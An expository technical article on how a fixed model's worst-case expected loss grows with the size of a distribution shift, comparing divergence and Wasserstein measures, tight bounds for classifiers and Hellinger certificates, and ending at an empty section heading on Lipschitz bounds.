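# How worst-case loss grows with distribution shift

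## What a worst-case loss curve is and how shift is measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a machine-learning system was trained on and the cases it is used on. For example, a model that reads chest X-rays may be trained on images from one hospital's scanners and then used on images from another's. Statisticians describe each set of cases with a probability distribution, the training distribution $P$ and the deployment distribution $Q$. They score the system's output on a case $z$ with a loss $\ell(z)$, which may be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, or the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. The expected loss is the average of $\ell$ over a distribution. Here, harm means expected loss on the objective the system's designers intended.

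Developers usually know P well, through data, and Q hardly at all. Sometimes, though, they can defend a guess at how far Q might lie from P. Hold the trained system fixed, choose a measure of distance $d$ and a shift radius $r$, and take the highest expected loss over every Q within that radius:

$$V(r)=\sup_{Q:\;d(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell].$$

The worst-case loss curve plots this worst-case loss against $r$. It starts at the expected loss on P (for a 0–1 loss, the base error) and never falls, because a larger radius admits every Q that a smaller one did. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Worst-Case Sensitivity*, study the curve for a fixed decision and point out that it is concave, and so steepest at the start, whenever $d$ is convex in Q. (Convex means that the distance to a blend of two distributions never exceeds the same blend of their distances.) One can also read the curve from the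 loss axis. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, fix the loss a user can accept and look for the smallest shift that pushes the loss above it, so the user doesn't have to name a plausible radius.

A loss measured on one new data set is much less informative than the curve, because it gives only a single point on or below it. If the X-ray model does almost as well at a second hospital, the curve may still be steep, because a third hospital at the same distance could have more of the patients the model misreads. A point above the curve is more informative. Unless it is due to sampling error, either the shift was larger than the stated radius or an assumption behind the curve is false.

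### Loss and excess loss

High loss under Q does not always mean that the system was a bad choice. Some cases are noisy, and nothing would predict them well. Excess loss, or regret, subtracts the part that no available alternative could have avoided:

$$\text{Regret}_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_f]-\inf_{g\in\mathcal F}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_g],$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the set of models the learner could have chosen. The two criteria can rank systems in opposite orders, as Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show with a small example. The task is to guess a number under squared loss, and only the guesses 0.3 and 0.6 are available. Under one possible Q the number is always 0.1. Under the other it is 0 or 1 with equal chance.

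| Guess | Loss if always 0.1 | Loss if 0 or 1 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Worst-case loss favours 0.6 because the coin-flip distribution has 0.25 of unavoidable noise, which dominates the comparison. Worst-case regret favours 0.3, which is nearly the best available guess for both distributions. But regret is not always the better guide. Agarwal and Zhang give an example in which one model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, and another has losses of slightly more than 0.5 and 0.4. Minimizing worst-case regret selects the first model because its loss on the first distribution is slightly lower.

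The difference also affects the curve's shape. Excess loss, or regret, is the maximum of many functions that are each linear in Q, so it is convex in Q. A curve of worst-case excess loss can therefore start flat and steepen, which a curve of worst-case loss cannot do when the distance is convex.

### Two meanings of misspecification

The literature uses "misspecification" in two senses. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, use it to mean that the assumed distribution is wrong. In their example, the data follow an exponential distribution but the statistician assumes a normal one. With a large sample, this may hardly matter for estimating the mean, but it can badly distort the estimated probability that a value falls in a given interval. Agarwal and Zhang use the word to mean that the model class may not contain the best possible predictor, as when the model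 can only fit straight lines but the true relation is curved.

Here "shift" means that the data come from the wrong distribution, and "model-class misspecification" means that the model class cannot express the true relationship. Either can occur without the other. When both occur they compound, because the best straight line through a curve depends on where the inputs fall.

### The distances

Suppose a population contains hard and easy cases, and a system fails on every hard case and no easy one. Hard cases make up 10 per cent of the population under P and 20 per cent under Q, so the system's error doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. The following are common measures of the size of this shift, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities under P and Q.

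| Measure | What it is | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, TV | Largest change in the probability of any event | $\tfrac12\sum\lvert q-p\rvert$ | 0.100 |
| Kullback–Leibler, KL(Q‖P) | Average log density ratio, over Q | $\sum q\ln(q/p)$ | 0.044 |
| Chi-squared, χ²(Q‖P) | Variance of the density ratio under P | $\sum (q-p)^2/p$ | 0.111 |
| Squared Hellinger, H² | Squared gap between root probabilities | $\sum(\sqrt q-\sqrt p)^2$ | 0.020 |
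| Largest density ratio, C | Greatest factor by which a case became more probable | $\max\, q/p$ | 2 |
| Wasserstein, W₁ | Least average distance that mass must move | $\inf\,\mathbb{E}[\text{dist}(Z_Q,Z_P)]$ | none yet |

The infimum in the last row is over all ways of pairing cases from Q with cases from P. It is undefined until we choose a distance between "hard" and "easy".

Conventions for these measures vary, which can cause mistakes. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) lists several of the differences. Some authors define total variation as twice the quantity above, some reverse the arguments of chi-squared, and some report the Hellinger distance while others report its square. The order of the arguments changes the value of both KL and chi-squared. In the example, KL(P‖Q) is 0.037, and χ²(P‖Q) is 0.063 while χ²(Q‖P) is 0.111. KL(Q‖P) is infinite if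 Q includes a case that has probability zero under P, and KL(P‖Q) is infinite if P includes a case that has probability zero under Q. All KL and chi-squared radii here put Q first.

TV, KL, χ² and H² are all $f$-divergences, which have the form $\sum p\,f(q/p)$ for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. They depend only on density ratios, so relabeling the cases or rearranging them in space doesn't change the value.

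### Reweighting and displacement

Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023) make this distinction in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*. Divergences describe errors in likelihood, where the same cases occur in different proportions, while Wasserstein distances describe errors in the outcomes, where the cases themselves have changed. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) similarly distinguishes sub-population shifts from data corruptions, and cites earlier findings that models robust to the former can still be vulnerable to the latter.

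Total variation and Wasserstein distance can rank the same two shifts in opposite order. Suppose every deployed photograph is slightly darker than any photograph in the training set. No deployed image then occurs under the training distribution P, so total variation is 1, its maximum, and KL is infinite, while the Wasserstein distance in pixel values is small. Now suppose the share of night scenes rises from 10 to 20 per cent, but day and night scenes themselves look the same as before. Total variation is only 0.1, but the Wasserstein distance may well be larger than for the darkened photographs, because night scenes are far from day scenes in pixel space.

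Some divergences allow Q to be more than a reweighting of P. A finite radius in KL(Q‖P), χ²(Q‖P) or C confines Q to cases that P can produce. Total variation and Hellinger distance stay finite even when Q contains new cases, and they do not measure how far those cases lie from the old ones. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that much of the literature uses "restricted" total variation sets, which exclude any Q with new cases. Two papers that both give a total variation radius may therefore maximize loss over different sets of distributions.

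### Loss is linear along a mixture

Let a share $t$ of deployed cases come from some new distribution N while the rest still come from P, so that $Q_t=(1-t)P+tN$. Robust statisticians call this contamination. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_t}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+t\,\big(\mathbb{E}_N[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\big).$$

This holds exactly for every $t$ from 0 to 1, whatever the model's smoothness or architecture, because an expectation is a weighted sum and the weights here are linear in $t$. It requires that both expectations are finite, the system stays fixed, and the loss on a case does not depend on how common the case is.

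Curves bend because their horizontal axis shows distance rather than $t$, the share of N in the mixture. In the two-outcome example, if N consists entirely of hard cases, the error is $0.1+0.9t$, and $t=1/9$ gives the Q of the table. Doubling $t$ from 1 to 2 per cent doubles the added error, from 0.009 to 0.018. Total variation takes the same two values, and the density ratio C rises from 1.09 to 1.18, so its excess over 1 also doubles. Chi-squared, however, quadruples from 0.0009 to 0.0036, and KL nearly quadruples, from 0.00044 to 0.00171.

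The quadrupling is general. *On $f$-Divergences* (2018) gives the identity $\chi^2(Q_t\Vert P)=t^2\chi^2(N\Vert P)$. *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for $f$-Divergences* (2015) approximates other divergences whose $f$ is smooth at 1 by $\tfrac12 f''(1)\,t^2\chi^2(N\Vert P)$, which is close for small $t$ if $\chi^2(N\Vert P)$ is finite. The factor $\tfrac12 f''(1)$ is one half for KL and one quarter for squared Hellinger.

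To convert from share to distance, suppose that along the mixture $d(Q_t,P)=c\,t^k$ for constants $c$ and $k$. Then a radius $r$ corresponds to $t=(r/c)^{1/k}$, and the loss rises by

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_N[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\big)\,(r/c)^{1/k}.$$

Total variation and W₁ both have $k=1$, so the loss rises in a straight line. Smooth divergences have $k=2$, so the loss rises as the square root of $r$. Gotoh and colleagues prove that the whole worst-case curve follows this pattern near zero, with the added loss growing as $r^{1/k}$ if the distance grows as the $k$-th power of any small perturbation. Their result applies to convex distances and a P that gives positive probability to each of finitely many outcomes.

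The loss curve can also be a parabola. The Wasserstein distance of order 2, $W_2$, takes the root mean square of the distances moved instead of their average. If the hard and easy cases are one unit apart, $W_2(Q_t,P)=\sqrt{0.9t}$, so the added error $0.9t$ equals $r^2$. (This accelerating curve does not contradict the concavity result because $W_2$ is not convex in $Q$.) For the same system and sequence of distributions, loss grows linearly in total variation, as a square root in chi-squared and quadratically in $W_2$, so calling it "linear in the shift" is meaningful only if the distance is specified.

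### Which distributions the radius admits

A mixture toward one N is a single path away from P, while the worst-case curve takes the maximum over every distribution within the radius. Which distributions the radius includes can matter more than the exponent. Suppose N consists of cases that P never produces. Then KL, χ² and C are infinite for any positive $t$, so no finite radius in those measures includes the mixture, however rare the new cases are. Total variation equals $t$. Squared Hellinger distance equals $2(1-\sqrt{1-t})$, which is close to $t$ when $t$ is small. Its exponent is therefore 1 for novel cases, compared with 2 for a smooth reweighting of familiar ones.

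An unbounded loss can make the worst-case curve infinite at every positive radius. In a variant of an example that Gibbs and Su take from the probabilist Richard Dudley, suppose all of P sits at zero, and move a share $r/n$ of it to the point $n$. The W₁ distance is $r$ whatever the value of $n$. If the loss is the distance from zero, the expected loss is also $r$. If the loss is the squared distance, the expected loss is $rn$, which grows without limit as $n$ does. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and $f$-divergence* (2021) finds that the probability of extreme values is also sensitive to small shifts. Within a Wasserstein ball of any size, the worst-case tail decays at a rate that depends on the order of the distance and not on the tail of the reference distribution. Shrinking the radius reduces the scale of the worst-case tail but doesn't change its rate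 of decay.

### Tight bounds

A bound is tight if some permitted Q attains it or comes arbitrarily close. Consider 0–1 loss with base error $e$ and total variation radius $r$. No event's probability can rise by more than $r$, so the error is at most $e+r$. If failing cases exist, moving probability $r$ to them from cases the system gets right attains this bound. The curve is then exactly $\min(e+r,\,1)$, which rises linearly with $r$ until the error reaches 1.

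Now allow only contamination, with a share $t$ of arbitrary new cases. The highest possible error is $e+t(1-e)$. With a base error of 0.1 the slope is 0.9 instead of 1, because contamination thins out all the old cases in proportion, including those the system already got wrong. Any contamination of share $t$ lies within total variation $t$, so the bound $e+t$ remains true. It has merely stopped being tight. (Gotoh and colleagues report half the gap between the highest and lowest cost as the slope for total variation, where the convention used here gives the whole gap. They count total variation double.)

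Whether a bound is tight therefore depends on the set of permitted shifts, and a bound that is exact for a broad set may be far too pessimistic for a narrow one. Tightness also doesn't indicate how probable the worst Q is. When the curve is concave and has a finite initial slope, its tangent line at radius zero is a simple upper bound at every radius, though it is generally tight only as the radius shrinks to zero.

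### What changes: inputs, labels or the relation between them

In supervised learning, a case is a pair made up of an input $x$ and its correct output $y$. Distances between distributions of pairs do not show which part changed. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) describes the usual types of shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, while the probability of each output given the input stays fixed. Under label shift, also called prior probability shift, the proportions of the classes change, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays fixed. Under concept shift, the relation between inputs and outputs changes.

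Label shift usually also changes the relation between inputs and labels, which is easy to miss from the name. Suppose a test detects 90 per cent of infections and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of healthy people. If one person in ten is infected, half of those who test positive are infected. If one in five is infected, 69 per cent of those who test positive are, even though the test and the disease haven't changed. This change has a known form, and the new prevalence alone determines it. Arbitrary changes in the relation have no such structure, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) argues that no method of inference can be robust to them.

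Covariate shift and concept shift cannot be cleanly separated where Q contains inputs that never occur under P. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the standard measure of concept shift is then ill-defined, because P does not determine a distribution of outputs at those inputs and the average difference in outputs can take arbitrary values. They instead pair each new input mainly with nearby training inputs, using a smoothed form of the Wasserstein pairing, and compare outputs within the pairs. Without such a method, the claim that the relation between inputs and outputs stayed the same on new inputs is an assumption that no amount of data from P can check.

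Reweighting avoids this difficulty, but when labels are noisy it can change how outputs depend on inputs. If the correct output is a fixed function of the input, any Q confined to cases from P keeps that function, so reweighting pairs is pure covariate shift. Suppose instead that, among examples with identical inputs, 90% have label A and 10% have label B. Making the B pairs five times as probable, and the A pairs less probable to compensate, lowers the chance of A from 90% to 50% while keeping the density ratio within 5. Agarwal and Zhang observe that most earlier studies let inputs and outputs vary jointly because the worst case then has a closed form, which it lacks when only the inputs may change. A worst-case curve computed over pairs is therefore an upper bound on the curve for covariate shift alone, and with noisy labels the bound may not be tight.

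## A classifier whose cases are reweighted

Suppose a classifier gets 5% of cases wrong on the distribution it learned from, so its base error under 0–1 loss is $e = 0.05$. Let $e'$ be its error under Q. If the radius is measured in total variation, density ratio, chi-squared, KL or Hellinger distance, the highest possible $e'$ depends only on $e$ and the radius, not on the classifier's architecture, the number of classes or the kind of input.

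### Two outcomes are enough

The cases divide into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. P gives the two groups probabilities $1-e$ and $e$, and Q gives them $1-e'$ and $e'$. An $f$-divergence averages a convex function of the density ratio, so by Jensen's inequality, replacing the ratios within a group by their average cannot increase the divergence. Any Q with error $e'$ is therefore at least as far from P as the pair $(1-e',\,e')$ is from the pair $(1-e,\,e)$.

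One such Q is exactly that far away. To build it, multiply the probability of every wrong case by $e'/e$ and the probability of every right case by $(1-e')/(1-e)$. The same reasoning covers the density ratio C, because the largest ratio in a group is never below the group's average. Finding the worst case now means finding the largest $e'$ that keeps a two-outcome distance within the radius. For $e'>e$ these distances are

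$$\mathrm{TV}=e'-e,\qquad C=\frac{e'}{e},\qquad \chi^2=\frac{(e'-e)^2}{e(1-e)},$$

$$\mathrm{KL}=e'\ln\frac{e'}{e}+(1-e')\ln\frac{1-e'}{1-e}.$$

The first three equations have simple solutions for $e'$, but the KL equation has to be solved numerically. In the table, $r$ is the radius, and the last three columns give the radius at which the worst-case error of the 5% classifier reaches each level.

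| Measure | Worst-case error | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\min(1,\;e+r)$ | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Density ratio C | $\min(1,\;Ce)$ | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Chi-squared | $\min(1,\;e+\sqrt{r\,e(1-e)})$ | 0.053 | 4.3 | 19 |
| KL(Q‖P) | numerical | 0.021 | 0.83 | 3.0 |
| Hellinger H | $\sin^2(a+b)$, derived below | 0.068 | 0.39 | 0.88 |

Under all five measures, the worst Q is a mixture of P and P restricted to the cases the classifier gets wrong. Loss is linear in the mixture weight, so the curves differ only because the measures give different distances between P and the same mixture.

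Worst-case error grows linearly with the radius under total variation and density ratio, with slopes of 1 and $e$ respectively. Under chi-squared, the added error grows as the square root of the radius, so the first five points require a radius of 0.053 and the next forty require about eighty times that. Under KL, the added error also grows like a square root at first. The worst-case error is 17.3% at a radius of 0.1 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), about 56% at 1 nat and 82% at 2 nats. It reaches 100% at $\ln(1/e)$, about 3.0 nats, because a Q containing only failures must make each of them $1/e$ times as probable as before.

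Suppose further training cuts the classifier's base error from 5% to 0.5%. At the radii where the original classifier's worst-case error was 10%, the new worst-case error is 1.0% under the density ratio, 2.1% under chi-squared, 2.5% under KL, 2.8% under Hellinger distance and 5.5% under total variation. The developer can therefore claim a tenfold reduction in worst-case error only by justifying a cap on the density ratio.

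A classifier that never fails under P stays perfect at every finite radius in C, chi-squared or KL, because these exclude cases that have zero probability under P. Total variation allows such cases, so the error can rise to $r$. But a test with no errors doesn't establish that the base error is zero. After 1,000 correct answers in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 0.3%, and a density ratio of 20 could raise an error rate of 0.3% to 6%.

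### The Hellinger curve

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, bound the loss of a fixed model over all distributions within a Hellinger radius. They define $H^2$ with a factor of one half, so $H$ runs from 0 to 1 and their $H^2$ is half the squared distance tabulated earlier. For 0–1 loss their bound is

$$e'\le e+2(1-H^2)\sqrt{H^2(2-H^2)}\,\sqrt{e(1-e)}+H^2(2-H^2)(1-2e),$$

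as long as $H^2\le 1-\sqrt e$. The formula becomes much simpler in terms of two angles, $a=\arcsin\sqrt e$ and $b=\arccos(1-H^2)$. Then $e=\sin^2a$ and $H^2(2-H^2)=\sin^2b$, and the right-hand side is

$$\sin^2a\cos^2b+2\sin a\cos a\sin b\cos b+\cos^2a\sin^2b=\sin^2(a+b).$$

The two-outcome argument gives the same expression. With $e'=\sin^2a'$, the Hellinger constraint is $\sqrt{ee'}+\sqrt{(1-e)(1-e')}\ge 1-H^2$, which simplifies to $\cos(a'-a)\ge\cos b$. The largest allowed angle is $a'=a+b$, so the bound is the exact worst-case curve for 0–1 loss. The condition on $H$ reaches its limit when $a+b$ is a right angle and the error is 1.

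| H | Worst-case error, base error 5% | Worst-case error, base error 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 12.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 23.8% | 7.8% |
| 0.4 | 51.4% | 29.4% |
| 0.6 | 79.6% | 59.0% |

For a small $H$ and a positive base error, the added error is close to $2\sqrt2\,\sqrt{e(1-e)}\,H$, or about 0.62 percentage points for each 0.01 of $H$ in the example. With zero base error this term vanishes and the error grows as $2H^2$, so doubling a small distance quadruples it. The quadratic part overtakes the linear part at $H=\sqrt{2e}$, which is 0.32 for the 5% classifier. The curve then flattens and reaches 100% at 0.88. (It can bend upward in the middle because $H$, unlike $H^2$, is not convex in Q.)

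The two growth rates correspond to two kinds of shift. A distance of 0.1 allows about 2% of cases to be new. If the classifier fails on all of them, an error of 0 rises to 2.0%, and an error of 5% rises to 6.9%. Reweighting can also raise the error of a classifier that already fails on some cases. If its error is 5%, a shift of the same distance can make those failures 2.6 times as common, which raises the error to 12.9%.

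### Other bounded losses

Weber and colleagues prove their bound for any loss between 0 and a known maximum $M$. If the loss has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ under P, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\mu+2\sigma\sin b\cos b+\sin^2b\left(M-\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{M-\mu}\right)$$

for radii that are not too large. Their proof represents each distribution by the square root of its density. These square roots behave as vectors of length one, and $1-H^2$ is the cosine of the angle between the vectors for P and Q. The rest of the argument limits how far an average can change when the vector turns through a given angle.

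Because the formula uses only $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $M$, a developer can compute the bound without access to the model's internals. The developer estimates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from a test sample drawn from P and adds margins for sampling error. The Hellinger ball has to be centered on P rather than on the sample, because any continuous distribution is at the maximum distance of 1 from a finite set of points. With 10,000 test cases and a measured error of 5%, the margins for 99% confidence raise the bound at $H=0.1$ from 12.9% to about 15.3%.

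$H$ is harder to determine. When only the class proportions change, a developer can compute it directly from the old and new proportions. When the inputs change, the developer would have to estimate it from unlabelled samples of Q, which Weber and colleagues describe as largely an open problem.

### How the bound fared on trained models

In every experiment, Weber and colleagues constructed the shift themselves, so they knew the distance. They computed bounds for four large classifiers:

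| Data | Task | Model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | Photographs, 1,000 classes | EfficientNet-B7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small images, 10 classes | DenseNet-121 |
| Yelp | Customer reviews | BERT |
| SNLI | Logical relation between two sentences | DeBERTa |

For these they bounded classification error and the Jensen–Shannon loss, a smooth, bounded measure of the gap between the predicted class probabilities and the correct label. They also bounded AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For AUC, they trained two-class models to tell water ouzels from stoves on ImageNet and birds from horses on CIFAR-10. AUC depends on pairs of cases, so its bound needs a larger radius. If each class shifts by at most $H$, the distribution of pairs can shift by up to $\sqrt{H^2(2-H^2)}$, which is 0.14 when $H$ is 0.1.

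The bounds were informative at small distances, which the authors say is a first for models and data of ImageNet's size. Earlier methods required the model to be smooth and required a measure of its smoothness, which is hard to compute for a large network.

The paper compares actual losses with the bound on 100,000 shifted class distributions from CIFAR-10 and Yelp, generated by thinning out some classes, removing others and adding classes that the model had never seen. Every observed error fell between the certified lower and upper limits, usually with a clear gap. This agreement is weak evidence for the method, because the theorem guarantees it apart from sampling error. The size of the gap is more informative, and the paper gives two reasons for it. Random sampling may miss the worst class distribution, and the Hellinger ball contains many shifts that no change in class proportions could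 produce.

The second reason alone can account for a large gap. Suppose the 5% classifier handles ten equally common classes and one of them disappears. Its average error can then rise to at most 5.6%, which happens if the missing class was one it never got wrong. The general formulas give these upper bounds for the same shift:

| Measure | Size of the shift | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio C | 1.11 | 5.6% |
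| Chi-squared | 0.111 | 12.3% |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 15.0% |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.105 | 17.7% |
| Hellinger H | 0.23 | 27.1% |

All five bounds are correct, so a developer who knows several of the distances can use the lowest. The Hellinger bound is loose here because Q could have concentrated on individual failing cases at that distance, but removing a whole class can't target those cases individually. No search over class proportions would find an error near 27% in this example.

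The paper's experiment with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, comes much closer to the worst case. In the training data the digits 0 to 4 are green and 5 to 9 are red, and in the test data the colours are swapped. The classifier has to predict which of the two groups a digit belongs to. It learns to use colour, so it is perfect on the training distribution and fails on the swapped one. For mixtures of the two distributions in varying proportions, the paper reports that the bound was "quite tight".

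Let $s$ be the share of swapped digits. If the classifier fails on all of them and on nothing else, its error is $s$. The two distributions being mixed have no cases in common, so $H^2=1-\sqrt{1-s}$, and the bound for zero base error is $H^2(2-H^2)=s$. The bound therefore equals the observed error at every mixture, apart from the sampling margin. The experiment confirms that a trained network can follow the worst-case curve, though on data chosen so that it would.

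Weber and colleagues also compared their bound with two certificates based on Wasserstein distance, from Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018) and Cranko and colleagues (2021). Neither could handle the large models, so the comparison used small networks of varying width and depth on synthetic data: two overlapping Gaussian clouds in the plane, with centres four units apart. The shift moved every point by the same vector $\delta$. The Wasserstein distance of order 2 is then $\lVert\delta\rVert$, the length of the vector, and the Hellinger distance is $\sqrt{1-e^{-\lVert\delta\rVert^2/8}}$, so all three bounds can be plotted against the same measure of shift.

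All the bounds approached the true loss as the displacement shrank to zero. As the displacement grew, the certificate of Sinha and colleagues soon became too high to be informative. Both Wasserstein certificates also loosened as the networks became wider or deeper, while the Hellinger bound hardly changed, because architecture affects it only through the mean and variance of the loss.

This comparison probably favors the Hellinger bound, because each cloud overlaps heavily with its displaced copy, and a move of one unit gives $H=0.34$. The slightly darkened photographs in the earlier example don't overlap with the training images at all, so $H$ is 1 and the Hellinger bound is useless, but a smoothness bound may still be informative.

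### The square-root law

The factor $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$ in the chi-squared and Hellinger formulas is the standard deviation of a 0–1 loss. For graded losses, the standard deviation also governs how worst-case loss grows under small shifts. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) derives this result for KL.

Lam first finds the worst Q within the radius. Attaching a price to the KL constraint (a Lagrange multiplier) turns the problem into an unconstrained one, and the solution multiplies the probability of each case by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its loss. Costlier cases therefore become exponentially more common, and a larger radius means a larger $\beta$. With $\psi(\beta)=\ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\beta\ell}]$, the worst-case loss and the radius are

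$$V=\psi'(\beta),\qquad r=\beta\psi'(\beta)-\psi(\beta).$$

For small $\beta$ the loss rises by about $\beta\sigma^2$ and the radius is about $\tfrac12\beta^2\sigma^2$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives the leading term of Lam's expansion:

$$V(r)=\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2r}+\frac{\kappa_3}{3\sigma^2}\,r+O(r^{3/2}),$$

where $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed deviation of the loss from its mean. It is positive when a few cases have unusually high losses. The expansion requires that the loss vary under P and that $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\beta\ell}]$ be finite for $\beta$ near zero, which every bounded loss satisfies and heavy-tailed losses do not.

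For the 5% classifier at a radius of 0.01, the square-root term alone gives 8.1%, two terms give 8.4%, and the exact value is also 8.4%. At a radius of 0.1, the square-root term gives 14.7%, two terms give 17.7%, and the exact value is 17.3%. The square-root term alone underestimates the worst-case loss at both radii, so it is an approximation and not an upper bound.

The expansion for the best case has the same terms, but with the sign of the square-root term reversed. At a radius of 0.01, the classifier's error could therefore fall to about 2.2% or rise to 8.4%. A developer who knows only the size of a shift can't tell whether the error will rise or fall.

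Lam extends the result to costs that depend on many independent draws from the same unknown distribution, such as the waiting time of the hundredth customer in a queue. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a function $g(x)$, which is the sum over all draws of the expected cost given that that draw equals $x$. If the cost is the total loss over $T$ cases, the standard deviation of $g$ is $T$ times that of a single loss. The standard deviation of the total loss is only $\sqrt T$ times that of a single loss, because independent fluctuations partly cancel. A shift in the common distribution affects every draw in the same direction, so its effects add up.

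The KL version of the problem came to statistics from economics. Watson and Holmes trace it to Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's work on macroeconomic models, which built on robust control theory. They contrast it with the statistician Abraham Wald's older minimax rule, which assumes the worst possible outcome whatever the evidence. They consider Wald's rule too pessimistic for practical use. The two approaches coincide at large radii, because the worst Q concentrates on the cases with the highest loss as $\beta$ grows. For the classifier, this happens when every case is a failure.

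### Why the exponent and the coefficient depend on the distance

Gotoh and colleagues prove the $r^{1/k}$ rule for small radii by bounding the rise in loss from above and below. If $d$ grows as the $k$-th power of any small change in the probabilities, each probability in a Q at distance $r$ differs from its value in P by at most order $r^{1/k}$. Loss is linear in the probabilities, so it also rises by at most that order. For the lower bound, they move a probability of order $r^{1/k}$ from the outcome with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. This raises the loss by the same order, and the new distribution stays within the radius if the constant is small enough.

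When the distance is convex, the curve is concave because distributions can be mixed. Let $Q_1$ be the worst distribution at radius $r_1$ and $Q_2$ the worst at $r_2$. An equal mixture of the two is at most $(r_1+r_2)/2$ from P, and its loss is the average of their losses. The worst-case loss at radius $(r_1+r_2)/2$ is therefore at least the average of the worst-case losses at $r_1$ and $r_2$. The same argument works for unequal mixtures.

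The coefficient determines which features of the loss matter. Gotoh and colleagues find that, for any smooth divergence, worst-case loss initially rises by $\sigma\sqrt{2r/f''(1)}$. Lam's leading term is the KL case. For chi-squared the rise is $\sigma\sqrt r$, which is exact until some case's probability falls to zero. Total variation and the density ratio have different coefficients. For example, systems A and B both have an average loss of 0.05, but A loses 1 on 5% of cases and B loses 5 on 1% of cases.

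| Measure | Initial rise in worst-case loss | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $r\,(\max\ell-\min\ell)$ | $1.00\,r$ | $5.00\,r$ |
| Density ratio | $(C-1)(\mu-\min\ell)$ | $0.05\,(C-1)$ | $0.05\,(C-1)$ |
| Chi-squared | $\sigma\sqrt r$ | $0.22\sqrt r$ | $0.50\sqrt r$ |
| KL(Q‖P) | $\sigma\sqrt{2r}$ | $0.31\sqrt r$ | $0.70\sqrt r$ |

When shift is measured by density ratio, A and B are equally fragile at first, but by the other three measures B is two to five times as fragile as A. Gotoh and colleagues note that the coefficient for a density-ratio cap depends only on the gap between the average loss and the lowest loss. They consider such a cap a poor choice where losses can be very large.

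In their inventory experiment, a seller chooses how much to order given 100 simulated demands that are mostly small and occasionally large. Minimizing the average cost gives an order of 24 units. Minimizing the worst-case cost gives an order of 18 under a density-ratio cap of 1.45 and 44 within a chi-squared ball. The order of 18 has a higher worst-case cost within the chi-squared ball than the order of 24, even though the order of 24 was chosen only to minimize average cost.

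This conflict disappears when the seller pays no penalty for running out of stock. A second experiment fitted a regression to the records of 299 heart-failure patients, and seven sets of permitted shifts led to similar models. The choice of measure therefore seems to matter most when there are rare, large losses.

Some studies penalize divergence instead of limiting it. They maximize the expected loss minus $1/\delta$ times the divergence, so a larger $\delta$ permits larger shifts. The loss then rises by about $\delta\sigma^2/f''(1)$, which is linear in $\delta$ and proportional to the variance rather than the standard deviation. This is consistent with square-root growth in the divergence, because the divergence of the worst Q grows as $\delta^2$. When such a study reports "linear" growth, the meaning depends on whether the horizontal axis shows the divergence or $\delta$.

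### Uncertain parameters and uncertain models

In these derivations P is a single known distribution. A Bayesian analyst has a family of distributions, indexed by an unknown parameter $\theta$, and a posterior distribution that says how plausible each value of $\theta$ is after seeing the data. Either part could be wrong. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give each part its own radius, $\varepsilon$ for the posterior and $\delta$ for the distribution of outcomes given $\theta$ (the likelihood). If $\mu_\theta$ and $\sigma_\theta$ are the mean and standard deviation of the loss when $\theta$ is the true value, then for a smooth divergence and small radii

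$$V(\varepsilon,\delta)\approx\mathbb{E}[\mu_\theta]+\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{f''(1)}}\;\mathbb{E}[\sigma_\theta]+\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{f''(1)}}\;\mathrm{sd}(\mu_\theta),$$

with the averages and the last standard deviation taken over the posterior. The square-root law thus applies separately to each source of error. Shapiro, Zhou and Lin had derived the likelihood term for KL in 2023, and the 2026 paper adds the posterior term and allows other divergences.

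As more data narrows the posterior to a single value of $\theta$, $\mathrm{sd}(\mu_\theta)$ goes to zero, so the posterior term vanishes. The likelihood term usually remains, because knowing the best parameter doesn't show that the model family was right. Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a seller who must set a price while uncertain how demand responds to it. The best price under the model is \$5, with an expected revenue of \$12.50, and demand has a standard deviation of 3 units. Even if the seller learns the demand line perfectly, a chi-squared shift of 0.02 in the distribution of demand around that line can cut expected revenue at that price by about \$2.10.

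## A model whose inputs are displaced: Lipschitz bounds

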